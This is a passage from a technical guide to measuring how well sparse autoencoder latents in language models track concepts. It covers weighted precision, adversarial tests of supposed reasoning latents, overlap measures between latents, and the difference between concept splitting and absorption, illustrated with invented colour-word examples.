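If the tester labels 100 tokens from each band, about 153 of the 300 will name a colour. The unweighted precision, 153 / 300 or 0.51, is far too high because strong firings make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of all firings. Weighting each band's precision by its share of firings gives 0.78 × 0.04 + 0.12 × 0.53 + 0.10 × 0.96, or 0.19, which is correct. The margin of error for this estimate is about 3 percentage points, compared with 4 for a simple random sample of 300. Most of the uncertainty comes from the weak band, so any extra labels should go there.

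These weights assume the natural base rate. If the test set has extra positives, the tester can apply the base-rate formula given earlier to each band separately. The medium band contains 32% of the colour words and 0.28% of the other tokens, so its precision would be 0.99 on a balanced test set and 0.10 on text in which one token in a thousand is a colour word.

When Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons, they divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, because many neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples but several at lower activations. A blinded researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. For the latents, the interpretations fitted the stronger intervals better. Equal intervals work well for finding where an interpretation stops fitting, but weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so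 an unweighted average over the intervals would overstate precision.

### Why weak activations are less precise

The Arabic-script latent had a precision of 25% when barely active and 98% when strongly active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic script. It is weaker evidence than a strong activation, partly because non-Arabic tokens are so much more common.

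Suppose a latent's pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 4 on colour words and −2 on other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 colour words and 99,000 other tokens, the latent fires on nearly all the colour words and on 2.3% of the other tokens, which gives about 2,250 false positives. Activations above 2 include 977 colour words and only about 3 other tokens, so precision is 99.7%. Activations between 0 and 2 include 23 colour words and almost all of the false positives, so precision is 1%. The latent separates the two groups well, but precision is low at weak activations because there are so many other tokens that even a small fraction of them far outnumbers the colour words in that range.

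Bricken and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the concept's direction, the latent will also partly respond to something else, which would appear mainly at low activations.

Weak false positives may have little effect on the model. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. So they weighted each firing of the Arabic latent by its activation, and found that most of the weighted total came from Arabic script. For larger models, they give only a heuristic argument that strong activations matter more. If latent B's average activations in the three bands are 0.5, 2 and 6, its weighted precision is 0.58. Weighted precision measures how much of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction comes from correct firings, rather than how often its firings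 are correct.

### Correlated concepts in one latent

Some false positives arise because two concepts often occur together. Training can then mix their directions in one latent, which may fire on either concept. One form of this, called hedging, occurs when the SAE has too few latents to give each concept its own.

Suppose an SAE has a colour latent but no clothing latent. Let c and k be perpendicular unit vectors for colour and clothing. Clothing is present on 32% of colour words, because they describe clothes, and on 2% of other tokens. If the latent has an activation of 1 on colour words and 0 elsewhere, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is the mean activation vector on colour words minus the mean on other tokens:

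d = c + (0.32 − 0.02)k = c + 0.3k

Because colour and clothing are correlated here, the latent's direction d includes some clothing. If they occurred independently, the two percentages would be equal and d would be c. If the latent's activation can now vary, the best reconstruction uses activations of 1.19 on colour words that describe clothes, 0.91 on other colour words, and 0.27 on words such as "scarf", which involve clothing but no colour. Firing on "scarf" reduces the squared error there by only 8%, but this still lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is large. The latent then has weak false positives, all of them about clothing.

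A badly chosen L0 can make latents mix concepts even when there are enough latents. *Sparse but Wrong* reports mixing when L0 is too low and when it is too high. If L0 is so low that only one latent can fire on the "red" of "red scarf", the colour latent has to account for the clothing as well, and its decoder direction tilts towards k. This tilt may cause few false positives, because a separate clothing latent can still be the one that fires on "scarf".

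If L0 is too high, the SAE can use surplus latents to correct each other's errors. Suppose two latents can fire on every token and there is no penalty on activations. The directions c − 0.2k and k − 0.2c are both wrong, but together they reconstruct a pure colour token exactly:

c = 1.04(c − 0.2k) + 0.21(k − 0.2c)

By symmetry, they also reconstruct a pure clothing token exactly, with an activation of 0.21 for the colour latent. So the colour latent fires on every clothing token, and minimizing reconstruction error does not favour the right directions. This explanation is consistent with the sharp drop in the first-letter detectors' precision at a high L0.

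Mixing is likely if most of the weak false positives belong to one neighbouring concept and the latent fires most strongly when that concept and the target concept are both present. False positives that are unrelated to each other look more like the tail of the bell curve.

### Three kinds of held-out text

Precision on held-out text can mean three different things, depending on where the text comes from.

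If a tester chose a colour latent using clothing catalogues, measuring its precision on new catalogues shows whether it scored well by luck in the first sample. Text from another source, such as news or fiction, shows whether the latent depended on something peculiar to catalogues. Someone can also write text to break the claim, such as a catalogue entry that describes fabrics without naming a colour. Like other hard negatives, this text can reveal what makes the latent fire, but not how often it misfires in ordinary use.

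In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used both a held-out split and separately constructed sentences. Their main data was GUM, a collection of about 252,000 English tokens labeled with 17 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For each part of speech, they fitted a linear probe to the latents of an SAE for Llama 3 8B and ranked the latents by their positive weights. They then kept the smallest group of top latents such that 95% of the training tokens with that label activated at least one latent in the group. Together the groups contained 498 latents.

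On GUM's test split, most groups still had a recall of at least 0.95. Coverage is therefore stable, but it is high partly because the researchers chose the groups to reach 95% on the training split. Specificity was much lower. For each part of speech, the researchers took the rate at which its own group fires on its tokens and divided it by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The result would be 1 if no other group fired and 0.06 if all of them fired equally often. The average was 0.27. With a recall of about 0.95, this means that roughly three and a half groups fire on a typical token, and only one of them is right.

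The constructed sentences used 160 nouns and 20 verbs in simple patterns such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". Average recall was 0.94 and average precision was 0.19, so about five groups fired on each token. Some false positives came from latents that fire on the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When Bondielli and colleagues added a word to the start of a sentence, these activations moved to the new word. First words make up a much larger share of these short sentences than of ordinary prose, so this problem would be smaller in natural text.

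Combining latents also lowers precision, because a group fires whenever any of its members does. If 30 latents each fire independently on 1% of the wrong tokens, the group fires on 26% of them. The low precision therefore applies to groups chosen for coverage, and a single latent from one of them could be much more precise.

### Testing "reasoning" latents

Text written to disprove a claim is most useful for abstract concepts, because examples of an abstract concept tend to share vocabulary. For example, step-by-step reasoning often contains the words "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so a latent for one of these words can look like a latent for reasoning.

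Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, using six open-weight models. They compared reasoning texts, such as worked solutions to maths problems, with general text from a large collection called the Pile. They cut the texts to 64 tokens, took each latent's maximum activation on each text, and calculated Cohen's d:

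d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 latents with the highest d in each configuration became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations. If the activations were roughly normal, the average candidate would activate more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random other text only 68–77% of the time. Many candidates were therefore weak detectors even before adversarial testing.

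For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, then inserted a few into non-reasoning text. They put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or replaced random words with them. They also inserted two-word and three-word phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They calculated d between the altered and original texts and classified each latent by its strongest result across these methods. In each configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates had a statistically significant increase in activation with a d of at least 0.2. In the main configurations, 23–66% had a large increase (d of at least 0.8).

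The figure of 45–90% does not mean that these latents fired on most of the altered texts. Suppose a latent never fires on the original texts and fires with equal strength on a share q of the altered ones. Then

d = √(2q / (1 − q))

A latent can reach a d of 0.2 by firing on only 2% of the altered texts, and a d of 0.8 by firing on 24%. Taking the strongest of several results also gives each latent several chances to pass 0.2. The large increases are good evidence that a few words can trigger a latent without any reasoning. The small increases show some sensitivity to words, but a latent with that sensitivity could still be fairly precise.

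Ma and colleagues tested the remaining candidates with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a language model. They took up to 20 latents per configuration and gave the model each latent's top tokens and some texts that activated it. The model proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting, and then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- non-reasoning text that contains the pattern, which counted as a false positive if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts;
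- paraphrases of reasoning texts that keep the reasoning but change the wording, which counted as misses if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The model had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each. It then classified the latent using all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 latents to be genuine reasoning latents, and classified 236 of them as something else with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that open a plan or an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

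This is strong evidence against the claim that any of these latents fires on reasoning as such. The thresholds are demanding enough that a weak response to a stray word would not have counted as a false positive. But the test finds counterexamples without measuring how common they are. A latent might fire on reasoning in 95% of natural cases and still fail, because a capable language model can write three exceptions in ten rounds. Testers should therefore also run this method on a detector known to be good, to find out whether anything can pass. The results also apply only to single latents. Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents or have a form that no single latent can capture.

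They give a theoretical reason to expect single latents to favour cues. Suppose reasoning text has one fixed component, such as a recurring word, plus variation spread evenly over n perpendicular directions. The variation has a total size of b, so its typical size in each direction is b / √n. An L1 penalty with coefficient λ reduces every activation by λ / 2 and sets smaller ones to zero. The expected share of the variation's squared length that survives is at most

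2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. With b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100, each direction typically carries only 0.1, less than the reduction of 0.2, and at most 5% of the variation survives. A cue of size 1 keeps an activation of 0.8. The model assumes a fixed set of ideal decoder directions, so it explains why cues have an advantage but does not prove that a trained SAE must prefer them.

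### Removing the cues and keeping the cues

The two kinds of counterexample can also serve as a test with measured rates if every latent gets a fixed number of each. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Two of the SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, process one token at a time. The others process the mean activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, and one of them, Mean-Chunk, learns to reconstruct that mean.

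The study covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 to choose one latent per SAE and held out the other 100 for testing. They set each latent's cutoff so that the latent fired on at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents. After fixing the latents and cutoffs, they had the language model rewrite each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed its usual cue words, and the other kept the cue words and topic but removed the reasoning.

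With the cues removed, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the latents from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The margin of error on the 66% is about 9 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. On the original passages, however, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall for reasoning overall, so its latents would have looked best without the rewritten versions.

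Wang and colleagues combine the two tests by averaging the latent's recall on cue-free passages with the share of cue-only passages on which it doesn't fire. A latent that never fires would score 50%, because it gets every cue-free passage wrong and every cue-only passage right, and one that always fires would also score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, so both token-level SAEs did worse than a latent that responds the same way to every passage. Joint-Chunk, which learns to reconstruct a chunk and predict its neighbour, scored between 59.2% and 64.0% in three of its settings, which is still far from reliable.

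The comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs because the cue-only passages had to contain words that strongly activated those SAEs' latents, with no equivalent requirement for the chunk-level SAEs. The researchers did this to imitate searches in which familiar words are absent or misleading, but the scores are therefore not a neutral ranking of the SAEs.

Part of the gap also comes from taking a token-level latent's maximum activation over the whole document, which gives the latent many chances to fire on a stray cue. Wang and colleagues tried averaging BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks before taking the maximum, and reset the cutoff. The share of cue-only passages that its backtracking latent correctly ignored rose by 24 percentage points, but the latent's recall on the original passages fell by 31 points.

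None of these rates measures precision on natural text. If 1% of documents involved backtracking, a latent with a recall of 66% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a precision of only 12%.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Rewriting a whole passage changes many things besides the cue, so a closer comparison uses two contexts that differ only in the concept. For the colour latents, the tester could replace "red" with "wool" in "She wore a red scarf" and check whether the latent stops firing at that position. A latent that fires on both words probably responds to something else in the sentence, even though its firing on "red" counts as a true positive.

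Klotz and colleagues built such pairs for images, as mentioned earlier, and used them to calculate the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. Each edit can add one attribute and remove another. The researchers first match one or more latents to each attribute, using ordinary labelled photographs. For each pair they then calculate

δ_add = A′ − A

δ_rem = R′ − R

A is 1 if any latent matched to the added attribute fires on the original image, and 0 otherwise. A′ is the same for the edited image. R and R′ are the corresponding values for the removed attribute. The score uses the averages over all pairs:

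TAPAScore = mean δ_add − mean δ_rem

Suppose there are 100 image pairs in which a solid belly becomes striped. The "striped" latent fires on 20 of the original images and 75 of the edited ones, so the mean δ_add is 0.55. The "solid" latent fires on 80 of the original images and 50 of the edited ones, so the mean δ_rem is −0.30. The TAPAScore is therefore 0.85. Latents that fire on every image, or on none, score zero.

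The bird pairs, called synCUB, come from the photographs in CUB. Klotz and colleagues gave an image-editing model a base photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, with instructions to change only that attribute. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, covering 43 attributes. A classifier flagged doubtful pairs for manual review. In a blind recheck, people rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly a tenth of all unflagged pairs may be faulty.

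The second set, synCOCO, uses COCO's everyday scenes and only removes objects, because adding a car to a kitchen, for example, would look unnatural. The score for this set therefore has no δ_add. Removal was also difficult, so only 2,534 of the 9,000 generated pairs remain, and people checked every one.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both sets, as expected. Among SAEs trained on CLIP's activations, a better match on ordinary photographs did not always mean a better response to the edit. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, while the adjusted matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same images, the two scores followed each other closely.

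On the everyday scenes, the matching score rose with dictionary size for all four types of SAE and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. The TAPAScore then fell for three of them, though JumpReLU's drop was the smallest and came only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents but had lower scores overall.

A larger dictionary has more latents that match a label by responding to what usually surrounds the labeled object. A latent for street scenes may have a high F1 for "car", but it will keep firing when an editor removes the car and leaves the street. This would explain the divergence, though Klotz and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Selection may also contribute, because a larger dictionary has more latents that match the label by chance, and these would not respond to an edit either. In both cases the matching score overstates how well the latent tracks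 the attribute.

### When the definition is too narrow

An apparent false positive is sometimes an error in the label rather than the latent. When Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for DNA sequences, their labelling rule accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. In a sample of tokens on which the latent and the rule disagreed, the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two cases. In one of the exceptions they describe, the latent fired on the characters that introduce a sequence, before any DNA had appeared. Removing the latent's contribution there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed, so "DNA is here or comes next" may describe the latent better than "DNA".

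Labels can also be narrower than the concept in the network. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a yellow head, a yellow crown and a yellow throat have separate labels but might share one latent for yellow. That latent would have many false positives as a detector of yellow throats, but it could be an excellent detector of yellow. Similarly, some of the latents that Ma and colleagues rejected may be precise detectors of phrases that introduce an explanation. Their tests show that "reasoning" is the wrong name for these latents, but not that the latents lack a clear meaning.

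A tester can make almost any latent look precise by adding its false positives to the concept's definition, so a new definition should be a single rule that someone could apply without seeing the latent's activations. "Colour words and clothing" doesn't qualify because it only lists what the latent fires on. The tester also has to apply the new rule to every context, including those where the latent doesn't fire, because a broader concept has more cases that the latent can miss.

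Latent A has 40 false positives. Suppose 24 of them are words that modify a colour, such as "dark" in "dark blue", and the tester considers changing the concept to "words that name or modify a colour". Precision would rise from 0.94 to 0.98 (704 / 720). If the test set has 25 such modifiers, recall stays at about 0.69 (704 / 1,025) and the wider definition is clearly better. If it has 150, recall falls to 0.61 (704 / 1,150) and F1 falls from 0.79 to 0.75. The latent then fires on only 24 of the 150 modifiers, so the original definition, which counts those 24 as false positives, is more accurate.

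The best time to make this change is before opening the test set. The selection set also contains false positives, and the tester can read them, revise the rule and relabel the whole selection set as often as necessary. A definition revised after the test needs new documents, which is easier if the tester set aside a second test set at the start. The tester should then report both results, starting with the precision under the original definition, so that readers can judge how much of the improvement came from changing the concept.

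## Comparing the firing sets of candidate latents

A search for a colour latent often turns up several good candidates. Comparing their firing sets shows whether they fire on the same words, which their separate scores do not. If two latents each fire on half of the colour words, they may share the same half, making one of them redundant, or cover different halves, making them a good detector together.

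Latents C and D are also invented and come from the same SAE as A and B. The test set is still 100,000 tokens, including 1,000 colour words. Latent C fires on 260 tokens, of which 250 are colour words (all 200 uses of "red" and 50 of the 120 uses of "gold" and "silver"). Latent D fires on 700 tokens, of which 660 are colour words. Both are precise (0.96 for C and 0.94 for D), but C's recall is only 0.25, while D's is 0.66, close to latent A's 0.68.

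### Three measures of overlap

Let a and b be the numbers of contexts on which two latents fire, s the number on which both fire, and N the number of contexts in the dataset.

- Jaccard index = s / (a + b − s), the share of contexts in either firing set that are in both.
- Overlap coefficient = s / min(a, b), the share of the smaller firing set that lies inside the larger one.
- Phi = (Ns − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)), the correlation between the two latents' yes/no firings. It is zero when they fire independently.

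The Jaccard index, used earlier to compare a latent with a label, is used here to compare two latents. The tester also needs their joint recall and joint precision. Joint recall is the share of positive contexts on which at least one of the two latents fires. Joint precision is the share of positives among all contexts on which at least one fires.

| Pair | Tokens shared | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient | Phi | Joint recall | Joint precision |
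|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 650 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.715 | 0.93 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 700 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

A and D are near-duplicates. They share 625 colour words, so D adds only 35 to the 680 that A fires on. A and C complement each other. They share 10 tokens, all uses of "red", and C fires on 240 colour words that A misses. Together, A and C fire on 920 of the 1,000 colour words with only 50 false positives, which is much better than any of the four latents does alone.

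A and B have a Jaccard index of only 0.139, even though 97% of A's firing set lies inside B's. This is close to the maximum for the pair, because the index cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one (720 / 5,000 = 0.144). A low Jaccard index can therefore mean that two latents rarely fire together or that one fires far more often than the other. The maximum also depends on the firing threshold. At the higher threshold considered earlier, B fires on only 1,100 tokens, and the maximum is 0.65.

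The overlap coefficient detects this containment but does not account for the difference in size, so a latent that fires on every token has a coefficient of 1 with every other latent. The coefficient also does not show which set is inside the other. Reporting the overlap in both directions is clearer: 97% of A's firings are in B, and 14% of B's are in A.

Phi corrects for the overlap that two independent latents would have, but for rare latents it can't fall far below 0. If A and C shared no tokens, their phi would be −0.004, almost the same as if they were independent. Phi also can't reach 1 when the two firing sets differ in size, and its maximum for A and B is 0.37.

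Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared these three measures and two others in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One is the Dice coefficient, which has the same formula as F1 and ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index. The other is the simple matching coefficient, the share of contexts on which both latents fire or neither does. It is 0.99 for A and C, and it is a poor choice for rare latents because it counts the many contexts on which neither fires as agreement.

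Li and colleagues used each measure in turn to group latents that tend to fire in the same documents, then checked how well the groups matched the latents' decoder directions. Phi gave the best match. This is a reason to use phi for mapping an SAE by topic, but it does not make phi the best way to find duplicates, because Li and colleagues counted two latents as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A and C would often both fire within one block of an article about flags, although they almost never fire on the same word. Telling duplicates from complementary latents requires comparing them on single tokens.

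### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two latents that fire independently on shares p and q of all contexts have an expected Jaccard index of approximately

pq / (p + q − pq)

If two latents fire independently, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.005 when each fires on 1% of tokens and 0.2 when each fires on a third of tokens. An index of 0.1 would therefore be strong evidence that two rare latents are related, but for two frequent ones it would be below the level expected by chance.

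The same effect makes rare latents look unusual. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tested whether a new type of SAE learns different latents from a standard one. To save storage, each latent's decoder direction in the new type can have nonzero values in only d of its 512 entries. For each of the new SAE's 4,096 latents, he found the standard SAE latent with the most similar firing set, and called the new SAE's latent novel if the Jaccard index of the two sets was below 0.1.

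At d = 7, 85% of the latents were novel by this definition. To find out how much of this came from rarity, Mendoza-Smith replaced each latent's firing set with 20 random sets of the same size. Of these random sets, 97% counted as novel, so a latent unrelated to the standard SAE would nearly always have counted as novel. At d = 200, the shares were 60% for the real latents and 100% for the random sets. At both values of d, the real latents overlapped with the standard SAE more than chance would explain. In the paper's main text, the novel share at d = 7 is higher for the real latents than for the random sets, but in the appendix figures it is lower.

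Random sets give one end of the scale, but a second standard SAE is a more useful baseline. When Mendoza-Smith compared two standard SAEs that differed only in random starting weights, 68% of the latents were novel. The 85% at d = 7 is well above this, so the restricted SAE seems to divide the activations differently. The 60% at d = 200 is slightly below it, so by this measure the restricted SAE differs from a standard one no more than two standard ones differ from each other.

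Firing rates also affected which latents counted as shared, defined as having a best Jaccard index above 0.5. Novel latents typically fired on slightly under 1% of tokens, and shared ones on 2.5% or more. At d = 50, only 20 latents were shared, and their median firing rate was 33%. Two latents that both fire this often have an expected index of about 0.2 by chance, even before any search for the best match.

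A tester can use the same method on a pair of candidates by drawing many random sets of tokens, each the same size as one latent's firing set, and recording how much each overlaps with the other latent's firing set. This test is lenient because real firings cluster in certain documents while random tokens are spread evenly through the text, so two latents for the same topic will usually overlap more than the random sets do. Moving each document's pattern of firings to a different document of similar length preserves the clustering and gives a fairer comparison.

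### Overlap among the positives

For latents that track the same concept, the overlap expected by chance across all tokens is the wrong baseline. A and C would share about 2 tokens if they fired independently across the whole test set (720 × 260 / 100,000). They share 10, which looks like a positive relationship only because both fire almost exclusively on colour words, and the tester already knew that from their precision.

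The comparison is more informative among the 1,000 colour words alone. A fires on 680 of them and C on 250, so independence predicts

680 × 250 / 1,000 = 170

shared colour words, with a standard deviation of about 6. The 10 observed are far fewer. Phi shows the same reversal. It is 0.02 for A and C on all tokens but −0.79 among colour words. For A and D, which share 625 colour words where independence predicts 449, it is 0.80.

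A strong negative relation among positives is good evidence that two latents divide the concept between them. Without such a division, most pairs would probably overlap more than independence predicts, because some cases are hard for every latent. If both latents miss unusual words, misspellings and ambiguous uses, their hits overlap on the easier cases. The standard deviation above treats tokens as independent, so with real data the tester should resample whole documents, as for the other scores.

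A and D each have 40 false positives and share 25 of them. If these errors were independent, the two latents would share almost none, so the overlap is further evidence that they respond to the same thing. Two latents that fired on the same colour words but had unrelated false positives might be tracking different properties that colour words have in common.

### Reading the measures together

Combining the measures usually narrows down the relation between two latents, but no single measure identifies it. In the table, "containment" is the share of the smaller firing set that is also in the larger one.

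| Relation | Recall | Precision | Jaccard | Containment | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good latent and a weak runner-up | High for one, low for the other | High for the good latent | Low | Varies | About the same as for the good latent |
| Near-duplicates, such as A and D | Similar | Similar | High | High | Slightly above either |
| Split concept | Well below 1 for both | High for both | Near 0 | Near 0 | About the sum of the two |
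| Absorption | Fairly high for the general latent, low for the specific one | High for the general latent, usually high for the specific one | Near 0 | Near 0 | About the sum of the two |
| Target latent and a broader one, such as A and B | Higher for the broader latent | Much lower for the broader latent | Low | High | About the same as for the broader latent |
| Target latent and an unrelated one | About equal to its firing rate for the unrelated latent | About equal to the base rate for the unrelated latent | Near 0 | About equal to the larger latent's firing rate | Barely above the target latent's |

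High containment can mean two things, depending on the larger latent's precision. If the larger latent is imprecise, like B, it is a poor detector of the concept because it fires on many other things. If it is precise, it covers the concept and the smaller latent covers part of it. For example, an SAE might have a complete colour latent and a "red" latent that only fires when the colour latent does. This is harmless because the red latent adds detail without leaving a gap in the colour latent.

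With a threshold of zero, partial absorption can look harmless because the general latent still fires weakly on "red", so containment is high. Containment falls sharply at a higher threshold.

### Splitting or absorption

The rows for a split and for absorption are almost the same, and A and C fit both. If this is a split, the SAE has divided colour into red (C) and most other colours (A), and has no latent for colour in general. If it is absorption, A is the general colour latent, but it does not fire on "red" because C has absorbed the colour direction there. Both explanations predict the same firings on every token, so collecting more firing data would not distinguish them.

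Decoder directions add some evidence. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal version of each case. In their model of a split, the parts fire on different inputs but have the same decoder direction. In their model of absorption, the specific latent's direction is a mixture:

d_abs = (d_sp + c · d_gen) / √(1 + c²)

Here d_gen and d_sp are perpendicular unit vectors for the general and specific concepts, and c is the strength of the general concept relative to the specific one. The cosine similarity between the mixture and the general direction is c / √(1 + c²), which is 0.71 if the two are equally strong and 0.24 if the general concept is a quarter as strong.

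The tester can therefore compare both latents' decoder directions with a linear probe for colour. Similar cosines, such as 0.6 for A and 0.5 for C, suggest that colour is split between the two latents. A much lower cosine for C, like that of the latent for "short" in the first-letter study, suggests that C mainly represents something else and also includes colour.

A low cosine could also mean that C does not carry colour, in which case the SAE has lost that information or stored it in other latents. The two ablations from the first-letter study would show whether C carries the concept on "red". A positive result would confirm that C belongs with A, but it would fit a split as well as absorption, since the parts of a split also carry the concept. The cosines help distinguish the two by indicating what else C represents.

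Even with both kinds of evidence, the difference is one of degree. A latent for red must represent the hue as well as the general idea of colour, so its direction would differ from A's even in a split. Whichever word is used, a claim about colour in this SAE has to include both latents.

### Decoder similarity and firing can disagree

Since comparing two decoder directions requires no data, it is tempting to use their cosine similarity in place of firing sets. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither can stand in for the other. They measure how far two latents fire together by

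ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the latents' activations and E is the average over inputs. Unlike the Jaccard index, ρ gives more weight to strong activations. The proof consists of two examples in which the latents reconstruct the network's activations exactly.

In one example, every activation vector is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a strength that is sometimes above 2. One latent has activation z when z is at most 2, and the other has activation z when z is above 2. Both have decoder direction g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but ρ is 0 because they never fire together.

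In the second example, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Both latents always have the activation z, and their decoder directions are g₁ and g₂, so their decoder similarity is 0 and ρ is 1. The firing sets are disjoint in the first example and identical in the second, so the same proof works for the Jaccard index.

The examples show what is possible rather than what training produces. A standard ReLU encoder could not produce the latent that fires only at strengths up to 2, because its activation cannot rise with z and then drop to zero. A sparsity penalty would discourage the second example, because one latent in the direction g₁ + g₂ could replace both latents with a smaller total activation. Milder versions are more plausible. Two latents with the same direction can fire on different inputs if something else separates those inputs, as the redness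 of "red" does for A and C.

The architecture can also make the cosine misleading. In the SAEs with restricted decoders, a direction with 7 non-zero entries has a cosine of at most 0.12 with a direction spread evenly over all 512, even if both latents fire on the same tokens. This is why Mendoza-Smith chose the Jaccard index for his main comparison.

Comparing the latents' effects on the model's output does not fully solve the problem. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by how the output changes when each latent is removed. If the later layers respond approximately linearly, this similarity equals ρ times the cosine between the two decoder directions after those layers have transformed them. Two parts of a split that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if they have the same kind of effect when they fire. The transformation can also reverse the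 result of comparing the decoder directions directly. Two latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers do not respond to the component that the directions share.

It is safest to compare both the firing sets and the directions of two latents. High similarity in both indicates that the latents are duplicates. The same direction with separate firing sets suggests that one concept is split between them. Different directions with the same firing set suggest two properties that always occur together in the test data, and the tester can look for new contexts that contain only one of them.

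### Following a split from one SAE to another

Comparing SAEs of different sizes makes splits easier to see, because a concept with one latent in a small SAE may have several in a large one. Matching each latent only with its most similar counterpart can miss these splits. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for all colours, and a large SAE divides that latent's firings between a "red" latent (20%) and an "other colours" latent (80%). Their Jaccard indices with the colour latent are 0.2 and 0.8. A tester who keeps only the colour latent's best match would treat the "red" latent as new.

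Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving quantities to new locations with the lowest total penalty. Each latent in the first SAE starts with its share of that SAE's activation energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. The method distributes these shares among the second SAE's latents so that each one receives exactly its own share of the second SAE's energy. The penalty for moving a unit between two latents is 2(1 − ρ). The result is a set of fractions, such as 20% of the colour latent's energy going to "red" and 80% to "other colours".

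They prove that in an ideal split, each part receives the share of the original latent's energy it has taken over. If activations are equally strong on all colour words, ρ is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for the "red" latent and √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for the other. The energy fractions, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to 1, which neither ρ nor a list of best matches would show. The result follows directly from their setup, in which the parts can receive energy only from the original latent. It helps a researcher interpret the fractions but does not show that the method can find splits in a real SAE.

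Absorption gives a different pattern if one SAE keeps the general and specific concepts separate and the other does not. The general latent sends the absorbed share of its energy to the absorbing latent, and the original specific latent sends all of its energy there too. If "red" accounts for 20% of the colour latent's energy, the absorbing latent receives that 20% plus all the energy from the first SAE's "red" latent. This contribution from a second latent distinguishes absorption from a split. This proof also considers only the latents involved, whereas in a full SAE thousands of others compete for the same energy.

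The correspondence between two latents can be uneven. In one pair, from two SAEs trained on a very small language model, both latents fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of what the second receives. As with containment, the fraction should be reported in both directions. The fractions also depend on which documents are used, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these fractions do not establish that two latents mean the same thing.

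### How many latents to include

If several latents share a concept, the tester has to decide how many to count. One way is k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the k best latents. Chanin and colleagues used it to find each letter's main latents, adding another latent only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

The colour latents show how the rule works if "at least one fires" replaces the trained classifier. A alone has an F1 of 0.79. Adding D raises it to 0.81, which is below the threshold, so D does not count. Adding C raises it to 0.93, so C counts.

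This rule also affects what counts as absorption, because Chanin and colleagues look for absorption only where none of the main latents fire. The 18% absorption rate for colour was calculated earlier with A as the only main latent. Under the 0.03 rule, C would become a second main latent, and none of the uses of "red" would count as absorbed. Whether a subtype's latent becomes a main latent depends on how common the subtype is. To raise latent A's F1 by 0.03 without adding false positives, another latent must fire on at least 44 of the colour words that A misses. A latent for a rarer colour would fire on too few, so A's misses on that colour could count as absorption. An absorption rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of main latents.

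### Building a group step by step

Ranking latents by individual F1 is a poor way to build a group, because the best latents may all cover the same contexts. Here the ranking is A, D, C, B, and the top two, A and D, are near-duplicates with a joint recall of 0.715. Klotz and colleagues instead look for the latent that best covers what the group still misses. They call their algorithm Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit.

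1. Start with an empty group and a list of all the positive contexts.
2. Compare every latent's firing set with the list, and pick the latent with the highest F0.5 score.
3. Remove from the list every context on which this latent fires.
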